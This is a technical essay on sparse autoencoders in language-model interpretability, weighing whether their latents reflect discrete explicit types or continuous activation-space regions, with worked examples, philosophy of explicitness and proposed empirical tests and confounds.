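# Sparse autoencoder features as explicit types: discrete units or continuous regions of activation space

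## What sparse autoencoders extract from a language model

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rebuilds that activity as a sum of a few units from a very large set. People can describe what many of these units mean. For example, one is active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and another on discussion of neuroscience. The units look rather like the types that a grammar or a programming language lists explicitly, such as plural noun, weekday or string variable. It is an open question whether the model itself has anything like such a list or instead holds the same information as positions in a continuous space, which the SAE then cuts into pieces.

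### Activations and the residual stream

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude, every layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research into how neural networks compute their outputs, write the step for layer $\ell$ as follows, leaving out a normalisation:

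$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The residual stream is the running vector $h$, which every layer reads from and adds to. An activation is the vector that a model computes at one layer for one token. In the residual stream of GPT-2 small, an early and much-studied model, it has 768 numbers. Later layers compute their output at a position from this vector and the vectors at earlier positions, so any information they use about a word, such as that it is a plural noun, must be encoded in those vectors.

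### Why single neurons are hard to read

A neuron is one number in the hidden layer of an MLP. Some neurons track one recognisable thing, but many respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call these polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. There is even less reason to expect one meaning per number in the residual stream, because no operation there singles out the axes. Rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights to match would give the same model.

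The usual explanation is superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposed that a network represents more features (properties of the input) than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction, nearly perpendicular to the others. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. Because the directions overlap slightly, an active feature also registers as slight activity in its neighbours, which is called interference. If features are rare, interference is low because few are active together.

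The smallest demonstration in "Toy Models of Superposition" compresses five features into two dimensions. When the features are often active, the network gives the two most important ones an axis each and drops the other three. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, the network stores four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five, arranged as a pentagon.

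That is a toy model, and superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress. Polysemantic neurons don't prove it either. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample with one neuron that is either on or off and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each predicting a different next token. The average prediction loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$ if the neuron fires for feature A alone, and $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$ if it fires for both A and B. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron even without superposition.

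### The linear representation hypothesis

Superposition, as Elhage and colleagues describe it, presupposes the linear representation hypothesis, according to which the model represents each concept as a direction in activation space and adds the directions together. The activation for "Tuesdays" would then be some amount of a weekday direction, plus some amount of a plural direction, plus other directions that depend on the context. Elhage and colleagues reasonably expect this because a layer typically begins with a linear map, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly stored feature in a single step. Features stored in other ways take more layers to unpack. A linearly stored feature is therefore explicit in at least the sense that later computation can use it directly.

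The strong form of the hypothesis covers every concept, while the weak form covers only some. Barez and colleagues find the weak form well supported, list counterexamples to the strong form, and treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), an early dissent, describes networks through flat-sided regions of activation space. It identified Elhage and colleagues' assumption of one direction per feature as perhaps its most fundamental difference from their work.

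The linear representation hypothesis does not require features to be discrete. A feature's strength along its direction can take any value, so a model could fit the hypothesis perfectly and contain no on/off categories.

### The encoder, the decoder and the rule for being active

If activations are sums of a few directions out of a large stock, one can try to recover the stock from many examples of the sums. Mathematicians call this sparse dictionary learning, and an SAE is a cheap way of doing it. In the notation of Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, it has two halves:

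$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list $f(x)$, with one entry for each unit, or latent. Most entries are zero. The decoder multiplies each non-zero entry $f_i$ by that latent's decoder direction $d_i$, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds up the results to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The latents and their decoder directions together make up the dictionary. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce the loss

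$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

where the first term measures the reconstruction error, $S$ penalises the use of many latents, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Nobody tells the SAE what a weekday is. Nor does this loss contain anything about what the language model goes on to do with $x$.

The function $\sigma$ decides which latents are active. It acts on the pre-activations, the numbers $z_i$ that come out of the encoder's linear step, and three versions dominate the literature:

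- ReLU keeps every positive $z_i$ and sets the rest to zero. The penalty $S$ is then normally the sum of the latents' activations (the L1 norm), since the plain count of active latents gives training no gradient to follow.
- TopK keeps the $K$ largest and sets the rest to zero. It needs no penalty.
- JumpReLU keeps $z_i$ only if it exceeds a threshold $\theta_i$, which the SAE learns separately for each latent. Here $S$ is the count itself, and training relies on an approximate gradient.

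A small example shows how they differ. It uses the activation $x = (2.0,\ 2.2,\ 2.1)$ and a dictionary of five latents. For simplicity, the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, so each pre-activation is the dot product of $x$ with $d_i$, and the biases are zero except where the table gives one.

| Latent | Decoder direction | Pre-activation | ReLU | ReLU, encoder bias −0.5 | TopK, K = 2 | JumpReLU, θ = 1 |
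|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | (0, 0.8, −0.6) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0.8, 0, −0.6) | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | (0.6, −0.8, 0) | −0.56 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared error | | | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

TopK and JumpReLU both rebuild the activation from latents 1 and 2: $2.0 \times (1, 0, 0) + 3.0 \times (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (2.0,\ 1.8,\ 2.4)$. That misses $x$ by $(0,\ 0.4,\ -0.3)$, a squared error of 0.25. Plain ReLU gets closer but needs four latents. A negative bias reduces these to two but makes both activations too small. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the L1 loss is still lower with the bias (2.75) than without it (3.04), because smaller activations mean a smaller penalty. Researchers call this underestimation shrinkage. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues explain in *Improving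 Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that the encoder has to detect which latents are active and estimate how strongly, and that the L1 penalty helps with detection but distorts the estimates. They split the two jobs between separate paths. Using a threshold has much the same effect.

Adding latent 3 at strength 0.5 to latents 1 and 2 would make the reconstruction exact. For the same $x$, latent 3 is active under ReLU without a bias but inactive in every other column. Whether a latent is off therefore depends partly on the SAE, so the zeros in $f(x)$ alone don't establish discreteness in the model. The number of active latents can also be an artefact. TopK forces the same number on every token, which its own proponents thought was probably a mistake, and *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) relaxed this rule to let the number vary with the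 input.

### Latents are not features by definition

Much of the literature calls the units of an SAE "features", which more or less assumes that they match features of the language model, meaning properties that the model itself represents. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) uses the safer term "latent", which refers only to a part of the SAE. A latent may match a feature of the model, part of one, or none.

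Good reconstruction does not show that a dictionary has found structure in the activations. Gao and colleagues point out in a footnote that an infinitely wide dictionary with only one latent active at a time could reconstruct every activation perfectly by scattering latents densely through the space, yet it would reveal no structure. Real dictionaries are nowhere near this limit, but the example explains why it matters that larger dictionaries often replace one latent with several narrower ones (feature splitting).

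It is hard to say what would count as a match, because researchers define "feature" in different ways. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. The first, "any function of the input", includes arbitrary mixtures such as cat-plus-car, and the second, "a property that humans understand", excludes whatever a model may have discovered that people haven't. They settled loosely on the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and admitted that this is slightly circular. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and has a causal effect on its expression. That structure can be a direction or a curved surface.

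### Where the labels come from

An SAE outputs a number for each latent, and researchers name the latents afterwards. The standard method is to run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages on which a latent is most active, and have a person or another language model describe what they share. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) show examples from each latent's top 20 inputs. For four latents with straightforward meanings, they also had Claude 3 Opus, a language model, rate how well roughly 1,000 activating passages per latent matched the proposed description. The passages with the strongest activations matched very well, but those with weaker activations matched less closely. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge latent also responds, more weakly, to other bridges, tourist attractions and monuments.

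A label written from a latent's strongest activations describes only those activations. It can also be too broad, and its score may not reveal this. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier study of neurons, in which one neuron fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "stop" still scored highly, because it covered all the true cases and the score gave little weight to false positives. They tested labels more strictly by reducing each latent to a token pattern and measuring precision (how often the latent fires where the pattern predicts it) and recall (how many of its firings the pattern catches). For one latent, the pattern had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, so its predictions were almost always right but it missed nearly half of the latent's firings.

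Even a label that meets both criteria describes only the inputs that activate a latent. Bricken and colleagues also wanted the label to match the latent's effect on later layers, and a list of top-activating passages contains no evidence about that effect. A label such as "plural noun latent" is therefore a hypothesis about the latent that needs testing.

### The hope of a complete dictionary

In the 1990s, neuroscientists used dictionary learning to break natural images into sparse components, which resembled the responses of cells in the visual cortex. Researchers later applied it to language models because of superposition, the hypothesis that a network packs sparse features into fewer dimensions than there are features. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) proposed that, if so, one may be able to recover the features by finding directions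 that can be combined, a few at a time, to rebuild every activation.

Bricken and colleagues argued that if some directions are meaningful, it is natural to suppose that there is a "basic set" of them from which all the others derive. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons and closely studied one with 4,096 latents. They deliberately avoided stronger algorithms, partly because they worried that these might recover information the model itself cannot access. An SAE is built much like an MLP layer, so the model can plausibly extract whatever the SAE can. They declined to take a side on whether models are really composed of features or features are a convenient description after the fact.

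Templeton and colleagues later trained three larger dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the latents were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4, with only 7% dead. However, when they replaced GPT-4's real activations with the reconstructions, its predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power, so the reconstructions leave out much of what GPT-4 uses.

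### Two pictures

Suppose an SAE has one latent labelled "Tuesday" and another labelled "plural noun". If the model's features are discrete, the model has a unit for each, either present or absent for a given token, and the SAE has found both units. If the features are continuous, the weekdays lie along a curve in activation space, with Tuesday between Monday and Wednesday, and the "Tuesday" latent covers one stretch of that curve. Another SAE might divide the curve elsewhere. Plurality would likewise be a matter of degree, with "dogs" high on the scale and "police" and "scissors" somewhere in the middle, and the latent's threshold, not the model, would set the boundary of "plural noun". It is also possible that the space is continuous but the later layers respond the same way to every point within a stretch and change their output only near its borders. In that case "Tuesday" would work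 as a type even though the model does not store it as one.

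## What would make a feature an explicit type, and how to test it

In a programming language, the type "string" is discrete in several ways. A variable either is or is not a string, the language has a single entry for the type, that entry covers all strings and nothing else, and later steps handle every string by the same rules. A latent may have some of these properties without the others, so someone who calls latents discrete may mean only one of them.

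### Four meanings of "discrete"

- On/off strength: all that counts is whether the latent is active. Whether its activation is 2 or 4 carries no further information.
- Stability: if someone trains the SAE again, with different random starting weights or a different dictionary size, the same latent comes back undivided.
- Category match: the latent is active on every member of the category and on nothing else.
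- A boundary in the later layers: the rest of the model treats all members alike and changes its response where the category ends.

A latent can easily meet one of these criteria and fail another. Suppose a latent fires on all prices and nothing else, and fires more strongly on higher prices. It matches its category perfectly, but its strength is not on/off. Another latent might always fire at exactly 3.0, but only when "Tuesday" opens a sentence. Its strength is on/off, but it matches the category "Tuesday" poorly. A direction for positive sentiment might appear in every dictionary while its effect on later layers grows in proportion to its strength, with no boundary. On the curve of weekdays, the whole Tuesday stretch could have the same effect on later layers even though each new SAE divides the curve in a different place. And a latent could match plural nouns perfectly while its direction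 has no effect on later layers.

Only the last criterion concerns how the model uses the information. A continuous space that the model uses in a nearly discrete way would meet that criterion but could fail the other three.

That possibility is worth taking seriously because the same non-linear function can behave either continuously or almost discretely, as Boleda (2025) points out in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language*. Her example is the sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. As its input goes from −1 to 1, its output rises from 0.27 to 0.73, so small differences survive. From 4 to 6, the output rises only from 0.982 to 0.998, so they nearly disappear. A network can learn to work in either range. Attention heads vary in a similar way. In BERT, an early language model from Google, one head links "its" sharply to the noun it belongs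 to, even with five tokens in between, while another spreads its attention over the whole sentence.

Boleda's definition of near-discrete behaviour is weaker than the boundary criterion. It requires only that a small part of the network have an interpretable causal role in encoding or processing a single piece of linguistic information. In one of her cases, changing the value of a neuron in a translation model turns the French past tense "a appuyé" into the present "appuie". The neuron clearly influences tense, but two translations can't show whether the change between them is sudden or gradual.

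### When information counts as explicit

To count as an explicit type, a feature must be explicit as well as discrete. Philosophers of mind have disagreed for decades about what "explicit" means. On the classical view, which *Mental Explicitness* (Steiner, 2005) attributes to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, information is explicit if a distinct physical unit encodes it by its form, much as a printed word does.

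The cognitive scientist David Kirsh challenged this in a 1990 chapter, "When Is Information Explicitly Represented?". In Steiner's account, Kirsh identified four properties behind the intuition that writing is explicit. A word has a definite location, it keeps its meaning in other contexts, that meaning is determinate, and a reader of the language can access it directly. Kirsh doubted that these properties simply carry over to minds, and he gave most weight to access. In his view, how explicit information is depends on how quickly the system can retrieve and use it.

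In arithmetic, for example, the numeral "5" gives the number five directly. "The fifth root of 3125" refers to the same number, but the reader has to compute it, and the seventeenth root of 762,939,453,125 takes more work. The measure also depends on the reader, since someone who has memorised the powers of five only has to recall the answer.

Kirsh turned this into four conditions, which Steiner lists. The symbols must be easy to separate from one another and trivial to identify. The system must be able to read them in constant time and within its span of attention. What a symbol explicitly encodes depends on the processes it sets off in constant time. "Constant time" means that the number of steps does not grow with the size of the problem. This applies fairly literally to a transformer, because each layer is one step and the number of layers is fixed.

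Steiner thinks that access is the wrong test, and two of his objections carry over to language models. The first is that information can be accessible without being present. A model's weights contain the fact that Wednesday follows Tuesday, and the model can use it when needed. Under a pure access test, that fact would count as explicit even while the model is processing a recipe. SAEs take only activations as input, so they can find only what is present for the current token. The second objection concerns information that only one process can use. A brain module may hold information in a distinct form that no other part of the brain can reach, and Steiner sees no reason to deny that it is explicit there. A latent that only one attention head reads would be a similar case.

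He proposes instead that a content is explicit at a given moment if a distinct physical structure occurs then and has the function of carrying it. The structure may share parts with others, as long as no two overlap completely. Superposition makes this criterion hard to apply. In the pentagon from "Toy Models of Superposition", all five features use the same two numbers and differ only in the pattern of values. None of them is explicit if "distinct" means a separate set of neurons, but they all are if it means a separate pattern. SAE research needs the second reading, since almost any direction in the residual stream involves all of its numbers.

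*Explicitness with psychological ground* (1998) takes a middle position, keeping a structural requirement but treating explicitness as a matter of degree. This position seems the most natural fit for a network in which information can be one layer or five layers away from use.

On all of these accounts, information can be explicit without being categorical. The numeral "5.01" is as explicit as "5". A model could therefore represent temperature explicitly, in a form any later layer could use, without having types such as "hot" and "cold".

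### Why linear readout is too weak

Neuroscientists have made explicitness measurable. In *Untangling invariant object recognition*, DiCarlo and Cox (2007) treat each image as a point in a space with one dimension for each of the roughly one million retinal cells that send signals from the eye to the brain. As a face turns or moves, the point travels over a curved surface, which they call the object's manifold. The manifolds of two faces, Joe's and Sam's, are like two sheets of paper crumpled together. The sheets never touch, so the signals contain enough information to tell the faces apart, but no flat cut can separate them. DiCarlo and Cox call such information implicit, and they describe the visual system as untangling the sheets in a series of steps until a flat cut can separate them.

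The test for a flat cut is a linear classifier:

$$w \cdot x + b > 0$$

Here $x$ is the pattern of activity, and the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ define the cut. A single neuron could plausibly compute this, so in Kirsh's terms the information is one step away. Language model researchers use the same tool and call it a linear probe.

A successful probe is decent evidence that information is explicit, but poor evidence for a type, since continuous quantities pass the test too. DiCarlo and Cox illustrate this with five made-up objects in a seven-dimensional space. Some projections of the space separate each object from the rest, and another lines up their poses, so that one can read the pose regardless of the object. Both kinds of information can also be read from real brains. Hong, Yamins and colleagues (2016), in *Explicit information for category-orthogonal object properties increases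 along the ventral stream*, found that linearly decodable information about position, scale, pose, perimeter and aspect ratio increases along the visual pathway and matches human performance at the last stage, the inferior temporal cortex. Their title calls this information explicit, although properties such as position are continuous quantities and not types.

A probe can mislead because it can find as many categories on a circle as the researcher has labels. Suppose the seven weekdays are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, and $w$ is the direction of Tuesday. Tuesday then scores 1, Monday and Wednesday score 0.62, and the other days score less, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Tuesday perfectly. If the circle instead holds the 365 days of the year, the dates next to the chosen one score 0.99985. The slightest noise would spoil the result, but in principle a threshold can still separate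 each date from all the others.

An SAE latent with Tuesday's direction and a threshold of 0.8 would also be active on all the Tuesdays and on no other weekday. It would meet the category-match criterion even though the circle contains no boundaries. The latent would also activate at the point halfway between Monday and Tuesday, which scores 0.90, but a comparison with labels won't reveal this if ordinary text never produces that point.

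### The tests and their confounds

Better tests measure what lies between categories, or what happens when someone changes the dictionary, the activations or the network. In the table, "discrete" means the model has separate units or clusters for its types, and "continuous" means it has positions in a space without boundaries.

| Test | Prediction if discrete | Prediction if continuous | Main confound |
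|---|---|---|---|
| Project activations onto a line from one category to the other | Two peaks with few tokens between them | One hump or an even spread | A small vocabulary forms clusters by itself |
| Fix a latent at a constant value whenever it is active | Little changes | Predictions get worse | Most of a rare latent's variance is on/off anyway |
| Compare a latent with labels | It is active on all and only the members | Errors gather near the category's edge | Surface cues and chance matches |
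| Train the SAE again | The same latents return | The cuts move | Frequent words hold latents in place |
| Enlarge the dictionary | The number of latents per category levels off | The number keeps growing | Discrete hierarchies split too |
| Repeat the analysis on a random network | The result weakens or disappears | The result may persist | Word identity survives random weights |
| Repeat it on Gaussian data with matched covariance | Real activations give a clearly different result | The results are similar if the space has no curves | Curves also differ from Gaussian data |
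| Interpolate between two categories | Logits stay flat, change quickly, then stay flat | Logits change steadily | Probabilities look abrupt in either case |

If the space is continuous but the model handles it in a near-discrete way, most tests would give the results in the "continuous" column. The two exceptions are that interpolation would give the flat–steep–flat curve and that fixing the strengths would barely affect the later layers.

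### Clusters that come from the vocabulary

To look for two peaks, a researcher averages the activations for singular nouns and for plural nouns, draws a line through the two averages, and plots where each token falls along it. Two separate peaks could mean that there are two types, but they could also appear because text comes from a finite vocabulary. If the sample contains only "dog" and "dogs" in many different sentences, each word will form its own peak, whether or not the space between them is continuous. Colour words would also form separate peaks, because "red", "orange" and "yellow" are separate words even though hue is continuous.

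The choice of direction can create peaks too. If a researcher labels 200 activations from GPT-2 small, which have 768 dimensions, A or B by coin toss, some direction will put every A at exactly 1 and every B at exactly 0, as long as the activations are linearly independent. Searching for the direction that best separates the labels and plotting the same tokens along it will therefore produce two perfect peaks, even though the labels are random. The plot is informative only for words that weren't used to choose the direction. It also helps to compare it with the same plot for arbitrary divisions of the vocabulary.

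A single peak does not rule out two categories either. When two equally common groups each form a bell curve of the same width, the combined distribution has two peaks only if the groups' averages are more than two standard deviations apart.

### Fixing the strength of an active latent

If only on and off matter, replacing every non-zero activation of a latent with the average of its non-zero activations should do no harm. But a rare latent will look nearly binary on many measures even if it is graded. For example, if a latent is active on 1% of tokens, with strengths spread evenly between 0 and 6, setting it to 3 whenever it is active preserves about 75% of its variance, because most of the variance comes from the difference between the many zeros and the few activations. The model's average loss over all tokens is even less sensitive, because the latent's activation is unchanged on 99%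 of them. A fairer test uses only the tokens on which the latent is active, and compares the damage from holding it at its average with the damage from setting it to zero.

Interference can also cause the opposite mistake by making the strength of an on/off feature look uneven. If the latent's encoder direction has an overlap of 0.1 with another feature's direction, and the other feature is present at strength 5, the latent's reading rises by 0.5 for reasons unrelated to the category.

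It also matters whether the researcher measures the damage in the reconstruction or in the model's predictions. If fixing the strengths spoils the reconstruction but leaves the predictions intact, the strengths do vary but the variation has little effect on the later layers, so the model would be treating a graded quantity as nearly discrete.

### Matching labels by chance

Comparing a latent's activations with labels shows how many of the activations fall on members of the category, and how many members the latent catches. If the category is plural nouns, a latent that only detects a final "s" would correctly activate on "dogs" and "houses", but it would miss the plural "sheep" and wrongly activate on "gas". Testing it only on regular plurals would therefore overstate how well it tracks the category.

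The size of the dictionary is another problem. If someone tests 32,768 latents against a label and accepts any association with less than a 5% chance of arising by luck, about 1,600 will pass even if none is related to the label. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this with knockoffs, which are artificial variables that vary together in the same way as the latents (they have the same covariance) but have no link of their own to the label. A classifier receives the latents and their knockoffs together. If a latent has no real link to the label, its knockoff is about equally likely to be the more predictive of the two. The number of latents that are clearly less predictive than their knockoffs therefore gives an estimate of how many are clearly more predictive only by chance.

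Enkhbayar applied the method to Pythia-70M, a very small language model, using 4,096 film-review sentences labelled as positive or negative. Of the 512 latents with the highest average activation, 129 passed at a setting that aims to keep false discoveries to 10%. The paper describes the remaining 75% as noise or spurious correlations, which goes too far, because a valid plural-noun latent should also fail a test for sentiment. The guarantee on false discoveries also depends on modelling the latents as Gaussian, which is a rough fit for variables that are never negative and usually zero. Even a flawless version of the test would establish only that a latent is related to sentiment, and a smoothly graded latent would pass as easily as an on/off one.

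### Refitting and enlarging the dictionary

To check stability, researchers usually pair each latent in one dictionary with the latent in another whose decoder direction has the highest cosine similarity to its own. The result depends heavily on the cutoff for counting two latents as the same. Suppose one SAE covers the circle of weekdays with seven latents centred on the days, and a second SAE shifts all seven by half a step, so that they are centred on the midnights between days. Each latent has a cosine of just over 0.9 with its nearest counterpart, so a cutoff of 0.9 would count all seven as matches even though every one has moved.

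Latents can reappear across training runs for reasons that have little to do with types. Activations for the word "Tuesday" cluster densely at one point on the days-of-the-week circle, and any SAE with low reconstruction error will have a latent near that point. A latent for a continuous direction, such as sentiment, can also reappear in every run. A latent's failure to reappear is therefore stronger evidence against a type than its reappearance is for one, provided the training runs were long enough to converge.

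Growth in the number of latents is just as ambiguous. If weekdays lie on a continuous curve, a larger dictionary can always cover it with shorter stretches, so the number of weekday latents should keep rising. But the number can also rise when the features are discrete. Suppose the model represents 100 nouns by one direction each and adds a single plural direction when needed, all of them on/off. An SAE with 101 latents can copy this scheme exactly, using two latents for every plural noun. An SAE with 200 latents can give "dog" and "dogs" one each and never use more than one at a time. The sparsity penalty favors this, so the plural latent may split into 100 latents, one per noun, even though nothing in the model is continuous.

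Where a feature splits is more informative than how many pieces it splits into. A discrete hierarchy should split along the same lines in every large dictionary, for example into plural animals and plural tools, but there is no similar reason to expect splits along a continuous curve to match. The two tests work better together, because one can train several larger dictionaries from different starting weights and check whether the new pieces match.

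### Random networks and Gaussian data

An SAE will produce sparse latents from almost any data, so a finding needs a baseline. One option is to run the same analysis on a model with the same architecture but random weights. Any result that still appears can't come from what the model learned. Some categories are more likely than others to appear in this control. A random network still receives real text, and its vector for "Tuesday" still differs from its vector for "Monday", so a "Tuesday" latent can appear without any learning. A latent for plural nouns in general can't arise this way unless the nouns share tokens, such as a plural ending.

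Another baseline is artificial data. The researcher measures the mean $\mu$ and the covariance $\Sigma$ of the real activations, and then draws random vectors with the same statistics:

$$\tilde{x} = \mu + \Sigma^{1/2} z$$

where $z$ is a list of independent draws from a standard normal distribution. These vectors have the same average and the same correlations as the real ones. They contain no clusters, no types and no curves, and any projection of them gives a single bell curve.

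Latents would still fire rarely on such data. A latent with its threshold two standard deviations above the mean is active on only 2.3% of the samples, and half of those activations lie within 0.28 standard deviations of the threshold. Sparse firing alone is therefore not evidence that a feature is discrete. If a feature is either on or off, most of its activations should be well above the threshold, with few just over it.

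Beating the Gaussian baseline shows that the activations have some further structure, but not which kind. The circle of weekdays, for example, is a curved space and would beat it easily. Separating discrete types from curved spaces requires a third baseline, built from known continuous curves.

### Interpolating from singular to plural

Interpolation is the most direct test of a boundary in the later layers. Take the activation for "dog" in a sentence that continues with "is" or "are", and the activation for "dogs" in the same place. Mix them:

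$$x(t) = (1 - t)\,x_{\text{singular}} + t\,x_{\text{plural}}$$

We put the mixture into the running model and move $t$ from 0 to 1. The model computes a logit for every possible next token, a raw score that it later converts into a probability. As $t$ changes, we track the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is".

Suppose this difference turns out to be $10t - 5$. It rises in a straight line, so the later layers have no boundary at all. If one considers only the two verbs, the probability of "are" is

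$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(10t - 5)}}$$

| $t$ | Logit difference | Probability of "are" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 0.007 |
| 0.25 | −2.5 | 0.076 |
| 0.4 | −1 | 0.269 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.731 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 0.924 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.993 |

The probability rises from 10% at $t = 0.28$ to 90% at $t = 0.72$, which looks like a switch within 0.44 of the path. Converting logits to probabilities is enough to produce this shape. If the logit rises in a straight line by $a$ in total and crosses zero halfway, the probability goes from 10% to 90% over a width of $4.39/a$. Doubling the logits at both ends therefore halves the width, with no change in how the model represents number.

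A real boundary would produce an abrupt change in the logit difference. For example, the difference might stay at −5 until $t = 0.45$, rise to +5 by $t = 0.55$ and stay there. All of the change would fall within one tenth of the path, whereas on the straight line each tenth of the path contains one tenth of the change.

Logits can also bend for uninteresting reasons, such as the transformer rescaling the vector to a standard length before each step. If the two endpoints are equally long and at right angles, the halfway point has only 71% of their length, and rescaling stretches it back out. A linear readout along the line between them then rises 2.8 times as fast in the middle as at the ends. "Dog" and "dogs" are probably much closer together than that, so the effect is smaller but not zero.

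This is why the test needs control paths of similar length. One control follows the path from "dog" to "cat" and measures the logits of words that fit one animal or the other. If those change just as abruptly, the steepness comes from moving between any two words, not from grammatical number. Another control compares the logits of "is" and "are" along the same path. Both nouns are singular, so the difference should barely change if the type is real. Repeating the test with many noun pairs would also help, because a shared boundary should lie at the same level of plurality for all of them, even where that is not the middle of the path.

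Finding intermediate outputs proves little on its own, because an ordinary transformer's logits are a continuous function of its activations and cannot jump. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (Marro, Evangelista and colleagues, 2025) draws a stronger conclusion from a related experiment, calling its results incompatible with a discrete interpretation. Marro and colleagues modified attention so that a token can last for a fraction of a step, which scales its weight, and asked models to count repeated words. As the four "apple" tokens in a prompt to Llama 3 grew shorter, the model's answer moved through the numbers from 4 down to 1. Across 200 such tasks, the models gave on average 190% more distinct answers than a fixed count would allow.

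The experiment is evidence against a model that treats tokens as indivisible symbols. But apart from their positions, four identical tokens at half weight contribute as much to attention as two at full weight, so "2" is a sensible answer for a model that computes the count from their total contribution. The answers also had separate peaks at the whole numbers, which later layers would produce if they sorted a continuous quantity into near-discrete bins.

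Another difficulty is that there may be no text that produces the points in the middle of a path. DiCarlo and Cox note that a population of neurons cannot produce most of the activity patterns one could write down for it, and the same probably holds for the residual stream. On the circle of weekdays, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is 0.22 of the radius from the centre, far from every weekday. The model's behaviour there may be poor evidence of how it handles weekdays. A path along the curve avoids this problem, but only if we know the curve.

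Some English phrases fall between singular and plural. Boleda gives the example of "a group of students", which can take "is" or "are" because the noun is singular but the thing it names is plural. These phrases give activations from real text, unlike the artificial mixtures. If the logits change at the same level of plurality in both cases, the boundary is much less likely to be caused by the mixing.

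## What the mathematics of sparse coding predicts

The discrete and continuous views can each be written as an equation for how activations arise, and from each equation we can derive what an SAE would find if that view were true. A continuous space without types can produce latents that look exactly like types, which makes it hard to infer types from an SAE's dictionary.

### A sum of directions and a sum of points on curves

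The direction model is the linear representation hypothesis with few features present at a time:

$$x = \sum_{i \in A} s_i\, d_i$$

Here $A$ is the small set of features present for this token, $d_i$ is a fixed unit vector for feature $i$, and $s_i$ is its strength. The manifold model lets the vector itself vary:

$$x = \sum_{i \in A} s_i\, v_i(z_i)$$

In the manifold model, each feature has a value $z_i$ as well as a strength, and its unit vector $v_i(z_i)$ moves along a curve or surface inside a small subspace as the value changes. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, give an equation for such a model and note that the direction model is the special case in which $v_i$ never changes. For "Tuesdays", the direction model adds a Tuesday direction to a plural direction, while the manifold model replaces the Tuesday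 direction with the Tuesday point of a single weekday feature.

Seven directions, of which at most one is present at a time, generate exactly the same activations as one weekday feature with seven separate values. The two models differ only if the weekday feature can also take values between those seven.

Modell and colleagues define a feature as a metric space, a set of values with a distance between any two of them. This definition covers both discrete and continuous features. The set may be a single point, for a feature such as "is Arabic" that is only present or absent, or a set of categories, with distances measured along a family tree. It may also be an interval, for years, or a circle, for hues. They then assume a continuous one-to-one correspondence between values and directions. If this holds, the representation has the same topology as the feature, so an interval becomes an unbroken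 curve, a circle becomes a loop, and seven separate categories become seven separate points.

It is harder to tell whether a model has a continuous or a discrete set. Modell and colleagues found that the order of the twentieth-century years along the curve in layer 7 of GPT-2 small matches the calendar almost perfectly, with a Spearman rank correlation above 0.99. But the data contain only whole years, so this result is compatible with either a continuous timeline or a hundred separate values whose distances follow the calendar.

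Their main theorem adds the assumption that the cosine similarity of two nearby points is a smooth, decreasing function $g$ of the squared distance $\delta^2$ between their values. Since $g(0) = 1$ and the vectors have length 1,

$$\lVert v(z) - v(z') \rVert^2 = 2 - 2g(\delta^2) \approx -2g'(0)\,\delta^2$$

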